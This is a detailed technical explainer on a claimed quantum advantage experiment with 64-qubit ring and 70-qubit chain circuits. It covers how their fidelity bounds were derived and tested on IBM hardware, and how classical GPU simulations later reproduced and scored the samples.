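The team describes k as large but doesn't give a number. If k were 100 and ε were 10⁻⁴, 2% fewer runs would pass. That drop is smaller than the 2.7% statistical error from the 1,389 strings the team kept, yet the fidelity would fall by about 0.03.

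*When Clifford benchmarks are sufficient; estimating application performance with scalable proxy circuits* (Merkel, Proctor and colleagues, 2025) made a similar connection between hard circuits and Clifford ones earlier. It showed that replacing a circuit's single-qubit gates with random Clifford gates changes the infidelity r (1 minus the fidelity) by an amount on the order of r², if the noise does not depend on the choice of single-qubit gates. That change is negligible when r is 0.01. For the ring, r is 0.62 and r² is 0.38, so the change could be as large as the fidelity itself. The bound from harmless faults does not require r to be small.

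### Why harmless faults are rare

A fault is harmless exactly when pulling its operations back to the start of the circuit leaves only I or Z on every qubit, since neither affects a qubit in |0⟩. A random Pauli operation on 64 qubits meets this condition with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, because each qubit has a 1/2 chance of getting I or Z. But faults near the input are pulled back through too few gates to look random, and the operations in a fault can partly cancel each other. The team therefore counts faults by weight, the number of single-qubit Pauli operations they contain.

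- **Weight 1.** The harmless faults are near the input. There are on the order of n of them, out of about n² possible faults in a circuit with n qubits and n layers, so their share is on the order of 1/n.
- **A fixed weight of 2 or more.** Once all but one of the operations are given, the last must cancel whatever Xs and Ys the others leave at the start. For example, a Z just before a CZ gate cancels a Z just after it on the same qubit. If only a limited number of operations can complete each pattern, the harmless share is on the order of 1/n².
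- **High weight.** If the combined operation behaves like a random Pauli operation, the harmless share is on the order of 2⁻ⁿ.

The team assumes that only a limited number of operations can complete each pattern, and it expects, but has not proved for these circuits, that high-weight faults behave randomly. The derivation also assumes that the noise does not depend on which random gates the circuit contains. The circuits have S gates in different places, and when a fault is traced back to the start of a circuit, each S gate it crosses can add a Z to it. A fault that is harmless in one circuit is therefore unlikely to be harmless in another. This argument covers noise strongly correlated across qubits and layers, as long as the noise is not matched to the particular circuit.

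Post-selection makes harmless faults more common among the faults that remain. The checks catch 93% of single faults, but they cannot catch a fault that leaves the entire state unchanged, including the check qubits. Harmless faults therefore make up about 14 times as large a share of undetected single faults as of all single faults. If the checks catch the same percentage at every n, this factor does not change how the share shrinks with n, but it matters at 64 qubits.

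The exponentially small share at high weight also helps little with the ring. At the mean CZ error of 0.18%, the 2,336 gates between data qubits produce about four faults per run before selection. Judging by the readout-corrected fidelity of 0.55, about half of the accepted runs have no fault, and many of the others probably have only a few. For such faults, the theory predicts a slow decline with n but does not give the constant factors, so the team used simulation.

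### Estimating the loss for the ring

The simulation draws random Pauli faults and tests whether the checks detect each fault and whether the fault changes the reference state. Both tests involve only Clifford gates, so a classical computer can run them quickly even at 64 qubits. The processor's exact noise is unknown, so Martiel and colleagues varied the overall noise strength and the balance between X, Y and Z faults. They used the largest loss they found, 0.010 with a standard error of 0.001.

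The probability of a harmless fault is highest at an intermediate noise strength. When the noise is weak, almost all accepted runs have no fault, and when it is strong, accepted runs tend to contain many error operations, which seldom combine into a stabilizer. In the team's simulations of circuits with as many layers as qubits, the probability fell exponentially with the noise strength and the number of qubits beyond a critical point.

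A rough calculation gives a loss of similar size. After the first CZ layer, each linked pair of qubits has the stabilizers XZ, ZX and YY, so three of the 15 possible two-qubit faults at each of the layer's 32 gates are harmless. If all 15 are equally likely, one of these harmless faults occurs in about 1.2% of runs (32 × 0.18% × 3/15). Such a run still produces the right state only if nothing else goes wrong, which is the case in about half of the accepted runs. The first layer alone contributes about 0.006 to the loss.

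The actual loss is probably well below 0.010. A T gate can make a harmless fault harmful only if the gate comes before the fault or between its parts. If all the T gates come later, they act on a state that the fault has left unchanged. Because the ring's T gates come late, as Qiu and colleagues showed, most harmless faults near the input do not lower the doped circuit's fidelity, but the bound subtracts them anyway.

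### From 0.38 to 0.349

The team subtracted the upper 97.5% confidence limit for the loss from the lower 97.5% limit for F₁, using the normal approximation for both. The limit for F₁ is 1.96 standard errors below the estimate. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than 5%, and the difference is a lower bound with 95% confidence.

With the rounded estimates and a standard error of 0.0106 for F₁, the calculation is:

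- Lower limit on F₁: 0.38 − 1.96 × 0.0106 = 0.359
- Upper limit on the loss: 0.010 + 1.96 × 0.001 = 0.012
- Lower bound on F₂: 0.359 − 0.012 = 0.347

The reported bound is 0.349. Rounding can explain the difference, since an unrounded F₁ of 0.382 would give 0.349.

Most of the reduction from 0.38 comes from the limited number of accepted runs used for DFE, not from harmless faults. With Hoeffding's inequality on the 80 stabilizers instead of the normal approximation, the same calculation would have given only about 0.06. The 95% confidence covers only statistical error, not the chance that the assumptions about the noise are wrong.

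### Errors that add up or cancel

Some errors are systematic. For example, a miscalibrated pulse may turn a qubit slightly too far in the same direction every time, which physicists call a coherent error. An over-rotation about the X axis has the form cos(δ) I − i sin(δ) X, where δ is a small angle. It combines "no fault" and "X fault" with amplitudes instead of probabilities, so successive errors can reinforce or cancel each other. Wallman and Emerson (2015), in *Noise tailoring for scalable quantum computation via randomized compiling*, note that the total error can grow with the square of the circuit's length, whereas the total from random Pauli errors grows only in proportion to the length.

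Coherent errors can break the simple bound. For example, suppose a qubit in |0⟩ undergoes two over-rotations about X, each of which alone would flip it with probability 1%. In the doped version, a T gate acts between them. The T gate has no effect on |0⟩, so the ideal final state is |0⟩ in both versions.

| Directions of the two over-rotations | Fidelity without T | Fidelity with T |
|---|---|---|
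| Opposite | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Same | 0.960 | 0.966 |
| Average | 0.980 | 0.980 |

When the directions are opposite, the errors cancel perfectly without the T gate but not with it. The only harmless fault is a flip in both places, which would have a probability of 0.0001 if the flips were random. The simple bound would then imply a fidelity of at least 0.9999 with the T gate, but the actual fidelity is 0.994.

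A second theorem by Martiel and colleagues adds a term for this effect. Let c_E be the amplitude of fault E, and let α(E) be the overlap between the ideal state and the state that this fault produces. The probability that a run passes the checks and yields the ideal state is

|Σ c_E α(E)|² = Σ |c_E|² |α(E)|² + Ξ,

where the sums run over accepted faults, including "no fault". The first term on the right is what random Pauli faults would give. The interference term, Ξ, collects the products of amplitudes from different faults. If both circuits pass the checks with the same probability, p, then

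F₂ ≥ F₁ − Pr(harmless | accepted) − |Ξ₂ − Ξ₁|/p.

The probability of a harmless fault is now calculated from the weights |c_E|². In the example with opposite directions, Ξ is 0.0198 without the T gate and 0.0140 with it, and the difference accounts for the entire loss of fidelity. For the ring, calculating Ξ₂ would require simulating the hard circuit, so the team needed a way to remove the term.

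Pauli twirling does this. In the example, we can put a Z before and after the second over-rotation in a random half of the runs. The two Zs cancel if there is no error, but because ZXZ = −X, they reverse the direction of the over-rotation. Half the runs then match the first row of the table and half match the second, so the average fidelity is 0.980 with or without the T gate. Twirling reduces the fidelity of the circuit whose errors had canceled by luck, but it lets us reliably estimate the fidelity of the circuit with T gates from the one without them.

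In a large circuit, each random choice of Pauli gates likewise multiplies a fault's amplitude by +1 or −1, depending on whether the fault commutes with those gates. For two different faults, the product of the signs is +1 as often as −1, so every interference term averages to zero. Only the probabilities |c_E|² remain, and the first theorem applies again.

Removing the interference completely requires ideal twirling. Wallman and Emerson proved that the method works for any errors in the hard gates (here, the CZ gates) if the noise has no memory and the errors in the easy gates do not depend on which gate the processor performs. They also showed that a small dependence adds only a small error. For noise with memory, *Noise Correlations as a Resource in Pauli-Twirled Circuits* (2026) found that twirling suppresses quantum correlations between the qubits and their environment to lowest order.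 *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) warns that ordinary twirling may not work directly for coherent errors in non-Clifford gates. The ring avoids this problem if its T gates are error-free, because the random Pauli gates surround only the CZ gates.

The team twirled each CZ gate separately because twirling whole layers would have added many single-qubit gates, especially on the check qubits. As a result, errors involving distant qubits may not average out properly. The team also used only 50 random versions of the circuit. Over 50 versions, a random sign that should average to zero typically averages to about ±0.14 (1/√50), so some interference remains. *Randomized compiling for scalable quantum computing on a noisy superconducting quantum processor* (2020) likewise describes complete suppression of coherent errors as the limit of perfect twirling.

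The remaining interference may still be small, because a random circuit itself scrambles coherent errors. Martiel and colleagues simulated coherent errors in a circuit with 16 qubits, 16 CZ layers and two checks. Even without twirling, the loss of fidelity from doping stayed within the limit for random Pauli faults.

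## What the IBM runs measured

The bound of 0.349 holds only if the T gates add no faults and the noise affects the reference and doped circuits alike. To test these assumptions, Martiel and colleagues ran the two circuits alongside variants whose fidelity they could estimate independently. The results agree with the bound, but none of the tests measured the fidelity of the circuit with 314 T gates. The tests differ greatly in the smallest error they could have detected. The most sensitive one puts S gates at all the T positions at once.

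### Choosing and calibrating the qubits

The ring used 76 qubits of the IBM Boston processor, 64 for data and 12 for checks. Each run applied 2,644 CZ gates, of which 2,336 were between data qubits and 308 were for the checks. IBM Boston uses the third revision of the Heron chip. According to IBM (2025), 57 of the 176 pairs of connected qubits on that chip made less than one error per 1,000 two-qubit operations. The ring needs 76 pairs, 64 around the loop and one for each check qubit, so the team had to include some pairs with higher error rates. The mean error of the CZ gates between data qubits was 0.18%.

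For the ring, the team looked for a closed loop of qubits with low gate errors and free neighbors that could host checks. The search it used for the 70-qubit chain shows how such a selection works:

1. Exclude qubits with a single-qubit gate error above 0.5% or a readout error above 2.5%.
2. Measure the CZ errors while many gates run at once. Exclude pairs with an error above 1% or a gate that takes longer than 98 nanoseconds (the standard is 68).
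3. Among the remaining qubits, find the nine chains with the lowest combined error that also have the most neighbors suitable as check qubits.
4. Measure the errors again on each of the nine chains and rank them. This step is necessary because gates that run at the same time disturb one another, and the disturbance depends on the layout.

When chains performed about equally well, the team chose the one whose check qubits sat closer to the middle, where errors tend to accumulate.

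The team recalibrated the selected qubits before each experiment. For the chain, it simultaneously tuned batches of CZ gates spaced apart on the chip, so that the calibration reflected the disturbance from other gates. A CZ pulse leaves a lingering distortion in the control line, and if another CZ follows quickly, the qubits rotate slightly too far about the Z axis. The team measured this extra rotation for several delays and inserted a compensating Z rotation before each CZ gate. It also averaged ten successive frequency measurements for qubits whose frequencies fluctuated strongly, probably because of microscopic defects in the chip.

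During each run, extra pulses on idle qubits canceled some of the noise that builds up while a qubit waits. The processor also measured unused qubits next to the circuit, which helped the team's separate filter find runs with persistent errors.

### Giving every circuit the same noise

A processor's noise changes over hours. If the team had measured the reference circuit in the morning and the doped circuit in the afternoon, a difference in noise could have made the bound wrong. The team therefore mixed the runs of all the ring's variants over a five-hour experiment.

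The team tested the chain in two sessions and divided the first into 100 batches of about three minutes each. In each batch, the team used five of the 50 random versions of the circuit it had prepared for Pauli twirling. It ran every variant in every measurement basis with those five versions, in random order, and included runs to calibrate the readout. Ten consecutive batches covered all 50 versions exactly once.

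All variants used the same 50 versions, so an unrepresentative set would distort the comparison between variants less than it would distort the individual fidelity estimates. Mixing the runs protects the comparison against noise that changes over time, but not against noise that depends on which variant the processor is running.

### The two hard circuits

The numbers in parentheses are standard errors in the last digit.

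| | 64-qubit ring | 70-qubit chain |
|---|---|---|
| Data qubits | 64 | 70 |
| Qubits including checks | 76 | 97 |
| CZ layers between data qubits | 73 | 70 |
| T gates | 314 | 468 |
| Strings kept | 1,389 | 2,051 |
| Stated sampling time | 14.5 minutes | 16.1 minutes |
| Reference runs accepted | 0.0383(4)% | 0.0590(5)% |
| Reference fidelity, F₁ | 0.38(1) | 0.32(1) |
| F₁ corrected for readout errors | 0.55(2) | 0.57(2) |
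| Largest estimated loss from doping | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Lower bound for the doped circuit | 0.349 | 0.284 |
| Fidelity without checks | 0.0029(5) | 0.0111(4) |

The ring's higher reference fidelity is mostly due to better readout. The ring has fewer bits to measure than the chain, and the processor misread each one less often (0.43% of the time on average, compared with 0.54% for the chain). After correction for readout errors, the two fidelities agree within their uncertainties.

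The ring paper gives two times for collecting the 1,389 strings: 14.5 minutes in the text and 972 seconds of device use, or 16.2 minutes, in the table of results. The table divides the total device time among the variants in proportion to their number of runs. The 20 million reference runs took about 93 minutes, so 972 seconds corresponds to about 3.5 million runs, of which 0.0397% passed. At the same pace, 14.5 minutes corresponds to only 3.1 million runs and a pass rate of 0.044%. The longer time fits better with the team's finding that the doped and reference circuits had statistically indistinguishable acceptance rates. About 90% of the device time is a standard pause of 250 microseconds between runs.

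Comparison with the circuit without checks shows how much of the fidelity is due to post-selection. That circuit's fidelity of 0.0029 has a statistical uncertainty of 17%, so the reported 131-fold improvement could plausibly be between about 100-fold and 200-fold. For the chain, the team measured this circuit in a separate experiment with its own calibration, so differences in noise could also affect the ratio. The comparison provides no evidence about the effect of T gates.

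### Acceptance rates and syndromes

The acceptance rates showed no evidence that the T gates cause X or Y faults. For the ring, the rates with and without T gates differ by about 1.2 standard errors, based on an estimated 3.5 million runs.

The team also compared the full distribution of syndromes. Twelve checks have 4,096 possible combinations of outcomes, and only one leads to acceptance, so the full comparison includes the rejected runs, which make up more than 99.9% of the total. The distributions agreed closely for all variants of the ring, which supports the assumption that the processor's noise was the same for each.

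Pure Z faults at the T gates would still escape the checks. Martiel and colleagues consider such faults physically unrealistic and argue that their fidelity measurements would have exposed them.

### Replacing T gates with S or Z gates

The processor performs T, S and Z gates by shifting the phase of later pulses by 45, 90 and 180 degrees respectively. S and Z are Clifford gates, so the team can replace every T gate with an S or Z gate and still measure the fidelity with DFE. If the phase shifts caused Z faults, this measurement would detect the resulting loss of fidelity, even though the checks could not.

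The Z replacements change only the signs of the reference state's stabilizers, so a harmless fault stays harmless and the fidelity should not change. The S replacements produce a different stabilizer state, so they can make harmless faults harmful and harmful faults harmless. An S gate can even lower the fidelity more than a T gate. If a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 suffers an X fault, a T gate before the fault lowers the fidelity to 0.5, while an S gate lowers it to 0.

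The team reports that the ring's fidelities with S gates support the bound. The chain results show how closely the variants agreed. The 468 T rows list lower bounds because the team could not measure those fidelities.

| Gates added to the 70-qubit chain | Session | Fidelity | Runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.32(1) | 0.0590(5)% |
| 468 S | 1 | 0.310(9) | 0.0589(5)% |
| 468 Z | 1 | 0.315(9) | 0.0576(5)% |
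| 468 T | 1 | at least 0.284 | 0.059(1)% |
| None | 2 | 0.31(1) | 0.0670(8)% |
| 5 S | 2 | 0.31(1) | 0.0687(8)% |
| 5 T | 2 | 0.30(1) | 0.0679(4)% |
| 75 S | 2 | 0.30(1) | 0.0686(8)% |
| 75 T | 2 | 0.36(3), by XEB | 0.067(1)% |
| 468 S | 2 | 0.33(1) | 0.0668(8)% |
| 468 T | 2 | at least 0.278 | 0.068(1)% |

All the differences in DFE fidelity are small enough to be due to chance. The largest difference in acceptance rate is in the first session, where the rate with Z gates is about two standard errors below the rate with no added gates. A gap of this size is not unusual among so many comparisons.

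To estimate roughly what this test could have detected, suppose each added gate causes a Z fault with probability ε, and every such fault ruins the run. Adding t gates then multiplies the fidelity by (1 − ε)ᵗ. With 468 S gates on the chain, an ε of only 0.02% would have lowered the fidelity by about two standard errors. At that rate, 314 gates would lower it by about 6%, for example from 0.38 to 0.36. The chain's S test therefore rules out a large loss from Z faults at the added gates, as long as T gates are no noisier than S gates.

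The S test cannot rule out a fault that occurs only when the phase shift is 45 degrees. The way the processor performs these gates gives no reason to expect such a fault, but ruling it out requires a test with T gates.

### Measuring the fidelity with 5 T gates

With 5 T gates on the ring, the team could still use DFE and measured a fidelity of 0.42(2). The 95% confidence interval, about 0.38 to 0.46, lies entirely above the bound of 0.349.

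The estimate is about 1.8 standard errors above the reference fidelity of 0.38. The theorem allows an increase, but with only 5 T gates, chance is a more likely explanation.

This is the only internal test that directly measures the fidelity of a circuit with T gates, but 5 gates are too few to reveal a small error in each one. By the same rough calculation, an ε of about 2.5% would lower the result by only two standard errors. The same error in each of 314 T gates would leave less than 0.1% of the fidelity. The test is therefore good evidence that the measurement method and the theorem work for real T gates, but weak evidence that 314 of them add no noise.

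Even this small number of T gates makes the measurement much longer. For the chain, the test with 5 T gates took 14,978 seconds of device time, compared with 2,853 seconds for the reference circuit in the same session. Both results had a standard error of about 0.01.

### Scoring the strings with 75 T gates

DFE is impractical for the version of the ring with 75 T gates, so the team switched to XEB. The team collected 1,197 strings and obtained a linear XEB score of 0.38(4).

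A single job with 56 processor threads, averaging 54,041 seconds (15 hours) per string, would need about two years, or about a million thread-hours, to compute all 1,197 probabilities. The quantum processor produces that many accepted strings in about 15 minutes.

The same test on the chain took an average of 1,046 seconds for each of 1,995 strings. The ring's calculations took about 52 times as long, even though both circuits had 75 T gates and the ring had fewer qubits. The number of T gates alone is therefore a poor predictor of how long a simulation takes, even for a program that specializes in circuits with few of them.

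Misread bits lower a DFE estimate more than an XEB score, so the score of 0.38 is not directly comparable with the DFE fidelity. The team rescaled the score to correct for this difference. With the ring's average readout errors, the adjustment lowers it to about 0.35.

The result is consistent with the bound but does not confirm it on its own. The 95% interval for the unadjusted score is about 0.30 to 0.46, which includes values below 0.349, and the adjustment lowers the interval. XEB also requires stronger assumptions about the noise than DFE does. It is still useful as an independent check because it uses 15 times as many T gates as the DFE test and has different possible sources of error.

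XEB is also more sensitive to T-gate errors than the DFE test with 5 T gates. An error rate ε of about 0.3% per T gate would have lowered the XEB score by two standard errors. That is still too high to rule out a large loss of fidelity in the full circuit, because 314 gates with this error rate would lose almost two-thirds of the fidelity. The team's simulator could not extend the test to all 314 T gates, but outside groups later scored the strings from the fully doped circuits. Qiu and colleagues obtained 0.390(34) for the ring, and Manabe and colleagues obtained 0.350 for the chain.

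### The decline in acceptance

The ring's acceptance rate fell during its five-hour experiment. The chain's acceptance rate also fell in both sessions, by more than chance could explain. Martiel and colleagues suggest that the calibration may have gradually become outdated, or that microscopic defects may have begun to interact with some of the qubits.

Midway through the chain's second session, the team paused for about an hour to recalibrate the single-qubit gates and the readout, and to adjust the electrodes that keep qubits away from defects. It did not recalibrate the CZ gates, which would have taken the longest. The acceptance rate rose visibly after the pause.

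The chain data also show why the team needed to mix the runs. The reference circuit's acceptance rate was 0.0590% in the first session and 0.0670% in the second, a difference of about 14%. Within each session, the variants differed by no more than about 3%. If the team had taken the reference fidelity from one session and the strings from the other, it would have had no good reason to assume that the noise was the same for both.

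Individual qubits could also have much higher errors than the selection limits allowed. The team had excluded qubits with a readout error above 2.5%, but one data qubit had an error of 7.5% in a calibration during the second session.

The decline does not invalidate the comparison between variants. When acceptance falls, later runs contribute fewer strings, so periods with higher acceptance count for more. This affects the reference and doped circuits equally if their runs are well mixed. The resulting fidelity is an average over the accepted runs and may differ from the fidelity in any particular hour. Longer experiments would collect more strings and reduce the statistical error, but the processor would also have more time to drift. The team has not yet determined which calibrations to repeat, or how often, to keep the fidelity and acceptance rate stable.

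## How classical computers later reproduced the samples and tested the bound

The IBM and Chicago team could not score the strings from its fully doped circuits because its simulators could not compute the strings' ideal probabilities. Other researchers computed these probabilities for the 70-qubit chain in August 2026 and for the 64-qubit ring in September. In November, a third group used eight graphics processors (GPUs) to draw its own samples for the ring, with higher fidelity than the quantum computer and in about the same time. These results overturned the claim that classical computers could not do the sampling. However, the scores of the quantum computer's strings agree with the fidelity bounds.

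### The public challenge

The day after the announcement, Greene (2026) reported in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* that the scientists had dared others to prove them wrong. Most attempts to do so appeared on the Quantum Advantage Tracker.

A classical run time on the tracker can be an extrapolation for one particular method. IBM describes an early entry from the company BlueQubit in which a trapped-ion processor took about two hours. The classical method did not finish in a practical time, so the researchers extrapolated that it would need 3.2 million years.

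The IBM and Chicago team has posted at least four circuits with built-in checks. The first, posted on 29 April 2026, had 70 qubits and no T gates. The 70-qubit chain came with the July announcement, the 64-qubit ring followed on 11 September, and a second 64-qubit circuit appeared on 10 November.

### Working along the chain

A simulator usually follows a circuit forward in time, which for 70 qubits can mean updating 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. Manabe and colleagues instead used tensor network contraction to work along the chain of qubits from one end to the other.

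Their method exploits a simple property of the CZ gate. If the first qubit is 0, the gate does nothing to the second, and if the first qubit is 1, it applies a Z to the second:

CZ = |0⟩⟨0| ⊗ I + |1⟩⟨1| ⊗ Z.

A program can therefore split the gate into two halves, one on each qubit, connected by a single bit that selects one of the two terms. Neighboring qubits in the chain share a CZ gate in every second layer, so 35 of these bits connect them over the 70 layers. The calculation then has three steps:

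1. Combine all the operations on the first qubit, from its starting state to its measured bit. The result is a table with one number for each setting of the 35 connecting bits, or 2³⁵ numbers.
2. Work through the gates on the second qubit. Sum over the 35 old bits and replace them, a few at a time, with the 35 bits that connect the second qubit to the third.
3. Repeat this for each qubit in turn. After the last one, a single number remains, which is the amplitude of one output string.

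The largest table takes up 256 GiB at eight bytes per entry. Its size doubles with every two extra layers but does not depend on the number of qubits, as long as the circuit has no more than twice as many layers as qubits. The T gates do not affect its size either, because a single-qubit gate changes the numbers in a table but not the connections between tables.

Manabe and colleagues also used an algorithm called Ratcatcher to prove that no other order of multiplication would make the largest table smaller. In their tests, halving that table to save memory meant splitting the calculation into many separate tasks and multiplying the total work. This increase grew rapidly with the size of the circuit.

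They divided each table among eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs in one machine and ran 32 such machines in parallel. A typical contraction took 32 seconds, and the 256 GPUs finished all 2,051 strings in 37.3 minutes. The logarithmic XEB score was 0.350, with a 95% interval of 0.298 to 0.403, which is entirely above the team's bound of 0.284.

This calculation only scored IBM's existing strings. To generate new ones, Manabe and colleagues proposed leaving the last eight output bits open, as in the scoring run. A program chooses the first 62 bits uniformly at random, computes the amplitudes of the 256 possible endings, and draws an ending according to their probabilities. For a Porter-Thomas distribution, choosing the first 62 bits this way gives a total variation distance from the ideal distribution of about 1/√(2π × 2⁸), or 0.025.

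Only 583 of the 2,051 strings (28.4%) would have to come from such contractions to match a fidelity of 0.284, and the rest could be chosen uniformly at random. Manabe and colleagues estimated that this would take 10.6 minutes on the same GPUs, versus 16.1 minutes on the quantum computer. They did not run the sampling, but the estimate is credible because they had already timed 2,051 contractions of the same kind.

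### Why the ring blocked this method

The calculation for the chain starts at an open end, where the first qubit has only one neighbor. On a ring, every stretch of qubits connects to the rest at both ends, so the table has to include the connecting bits at both. With 70 qubits and 70 layers, the largest table grows from 2³⁵ entries for the chain to 2⁷⁰ for the ring.

A program could cut the ring open by fixing the 35 bits that connect one pair of neighbors. Each setting of those bits leaves a chain that fits in memory, but the program has to add up the results from all 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, chains. Manabe and colleagues estimated that computing one output probability of the team's 64-qubit ring would take about 8.5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At the speed they measured, 1,024 H100 GPUs would need more than a century.

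They considered other ways to defeat their method. A deeper chain would eventually exceed the available memory, but 1,024 H100s could in principle hold the table for up to about 86 layers, and every added layer brings more hardware errors. Two-qubit gates that split into four terms instead of two would double the exponent, but a general gate of this kind is not a Clifford gate, so the checks would no longer work. Closing the chain into a loop needs only one extra CZ gate in every second layer, if the chip has a suitable loop of qubits.

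The IBM and Chicago team adopted the ring, and Manabe, Gu and Pan coauthored the revised paper. In it, Martiel and colleagues say that the simulation of the chain independently verified their fidelity estimate. They describe simulating the ring as infeasible with current tensor network and stabilizer methods, but they expect simulation times to change as algorithms and classical hardware improve.

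### Computing the ring's probabilities

On 22 September, eleven days after the team posted the ring, an entry by K. Renaud appeared on the tracker. Renaud's program, dcs-rankwidth, computed the exact probabilities of the 1,389 strings that the quantum computer had produced. Qiu and colleagues, who built on this program, used its results to calculate a linear XEB score of 0.390(34) for the strings.

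Renaud's method turns the doped circuit into a larger Clifford circuit. It replaces each T gate with a CNOT gate and an extra qubit that starts in |0⟩. The CNOT gate flips the extra qubit if the data qubit is 1, so if the data qubit is in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, the pair ends up in α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. The program then projects the extra qubit onto ⟨0| + e^(iπ/4)⟨1|. This leaves the data qubit in α|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)β|1⟩, the state the T gate would have produced.

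Before these projections, the 64 data qubits and 314 extra qubits are in a stabilizer state. The program can therefore represent them as a graph state with 378 vertices, up to single-qubit Clifford gates. The amplitude of an output string is a sum over all possible values of the 314 extra bits.

Adding up 2³¹⁴ terms one by one would be impossible, so the program processes the vertices in order and keeps a running table. The size of the table depends on the edges between the processed vertices and the remaining ones. Suppose three processed vertices have edges to exactly the same remaining vertices. The rest of the sum then depends only on whether their three bits contain an even or odd number of 1s, so the table needs two entries instead of eight.

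In general, the table has 2ʳ entries, where r is the cut rank between the processed and remaining vertices. The cut rank is the number of independent parities on which the rest of the sum depends. An order's width is the largest r along it. The best known order for the ring, from Renaud's work, has width 36. Nobody has shown that it is optimal; Qiu and colleagues proved only that every order has a width of at least 10.

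### Drawing new samples for the ring

Qiu and colleagues reduced the memory that the calculation needs. They updated each table in place, and they split the sum into four parts with width 34. The largest table then takes up 128 GiB and fits on a single NVIDIA H200 GPU. To draw a sample, their program does the following:

1. Choose the first 44 bits by coin toss.
2. Process the graph with the last 20 bits left open, which gives the 2²⁰ amplitudes of all possible endings. This takes about 4.9 seconds.
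3. Draw an ending according to the probabilities in this block.

The first step treats all beginnings as equally likely, as in the proposed method for the chain. This approximation is much more accurate here because each beginning's probability is a sum of about a million probabilities, whose differences mostly average out. The formula from Manabe and colleagues predicts a total variation distance of 0.0004 for 20 open bits.

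To find a lower bound on the sampler's own fidelity, Qiu and colleagues selected 64 of the 1,389 samples for an audit before the run. They recomputed the blocks of these samples at higher numerical precision and compared them with the blocks the sampler had used. From these comparisons, they concluded with 95% confidence that the fidelity was at least 0.908.

The bound is not closer to 1 because the audit covered only 64 blocks. If 4.6% of all blocks were completely wrong, an audit of that size would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. Even a perfect sampler could not have achieved a bound above 0.911. The audited blocks suggest that the sampler was much better than the bound guarantees. Their average contribution to the total variation distance was 0.00039, almost exactly what the formula predicts.

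| | Quantum computer | Eight H200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Strings for the 64-qubit ring | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Time | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |
| Fidelity, 95% lower bound | 0.349 | 0.908 |
| Linear XEB | 0.390(34) | 1.009(38) |

The quantum computer's fidelity bound applies to the physical state it prepared, while the classical bound applies to a hypothetical state whose measurement would produce the sampler's strings. Both limit how far the output distribution can be from the ideal one, which is what matters for the sampling task. The classical bound also assumes that the high-precision blocks are correct and that the pseudorandom beginnings behave like true coin tosses.

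Qiu and colleagues regard the two run times as equal, because the classical figure leaves out queueing and some of the start-up time. It also leaves out the audit (86 seconds per GPU) and the scoring of all the samples (about four GPU-hours), neither of which is needed to produce the strings. However, a classical sampler that only had to match the hardware's XEB score could compute 39% of the strings and pick the rest uniformly at random, which would take the same eight GPUs about six minutes.

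### The earlier circuit without T gates

Qiu and colleagues also sampled the undoped 70-qubit circuit from April. It prepares a graph state with a Clifford circuit and 27 checks, then rotates each qubit so that it is not measured in a Clifford basis (X, Y or Z). The quantum computer had produced 1,726 strings in 1,950 seconds, and the measured fidelity of the graph state was 0.37(2). The experimenters had estimated classical run times of up to 10²⁵ seconds.

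The strong entanglement that makes this circuit hard for some simulators also makes it easy to sample. Measuring the first qubit of the two-qubit state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 in any basis gives either result with equal probability and puts the second qubit in a known state. Qiu and colleagues divided the 70 qubits into two halves that are as strongly entangled as possible. The 35 bits from one half are then independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the rotations. The program only has to compute the resulting state of the other half, which has 2³⁵ amplitudes and fits on two GPUs.

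Apart from rounding errors, the method samples from the exact distribution. Eight GPUs produced and scored 1,726 strings in 1,265 seconds. These strings and a second batch of the same size had a combined linear XEB of 1.025(24), compared with 0.466(31) for the quantum computer's strings. Another contributor to the tracker sampled the circuit exactly on ordinary processors, which took longer.

### The conflict between checks and early T gates

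The method for the ring works because the checks push the T gates toward the end of the circuit, with only one of the 314 in the first 50 layers. To measure the effect on simulation, Qiu and colleagues divided the circuit into an early part and a late part and proved a limit on the width w of the best order:

w ≤ κ + e + 1 + g.

- κ is the number of independent T gates in the early part. T gates count as independent if their rotations, pulled back to the start of the circuit, flip independent sets of qubits.
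- e is the largest entanglement, in bits, that the early Clifford gates create across a set of cuts through the qubits.
- g is the largest number of late two-qubit gates that cross one of these cuts.

The formula does not include the late T gates. They add vertices to the graph and lengthen the calculation in proportion to their number, but they do not enlarge the table. If the division comes after layer 52 of the ring, the limit is 2 + 31 + 1 + 22 = 56, and T gates account for only 2 of the 56. The best known width is 36, so the limit is loose.

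Qiu and colleagues got more direct evidence from a numerical experiment. They moved some of the ring's T gates to random positions in the first half of the circuit, ignoring the checks, and searched for the best order each time. The width grew by about 0.4 for each gate moved, from 39 for the original circuit to 54 with 36 early T gates. (A short search finds a width of 39 for the original ring, not 36.) An increase of 15 makes the table about 33,000 times as large. Their program can handle a width of about 40, and the circuit exceeded that with six early T gates.

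This suggests a general law in which more checks leave less room for T gates and so make a circuit easier to simulate, while harder circuits must have weaker fidelity bounds. Qiu and colleagues looked for such a law and found counterexamples to each step:

- The number of checks does not determine how many T gates fit. A single check that applies X to every qubit detects every single Z fault at that point in the circuit, so it allows no T gates there. Any number of checks made only of Zs would allow them everywhere.
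- Allowing many T gates does not necessarily weaken the fidelity bound. Some circuits have room for arbitrarily many T gates without any loss of certified fidelity.
- A lack of early positions for T gates does not guarantee a small width. They constructed circuits with one check and no such positions whose width grows without limit. Other classical methods simulate these circuits easily, which also shows that a large width does not prove hardness.

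Their tests on random rings suggest that a better compromise is possible. In 64-qubit circuits with 64 layers and 16 checks, only about 6% of the early positions allowed a T gate, but the T gates in those positions were almost as independent as possible for 64 qubits. For one such circuit, a more thorough search for checks reduced the number of early positions from 511 to 77, yet κ stayed at its maximum of 64. The team's ring, with 73 layers and only one independent T gate in its first half, is more like the 96-layer circuits, which had almost no early positions left.

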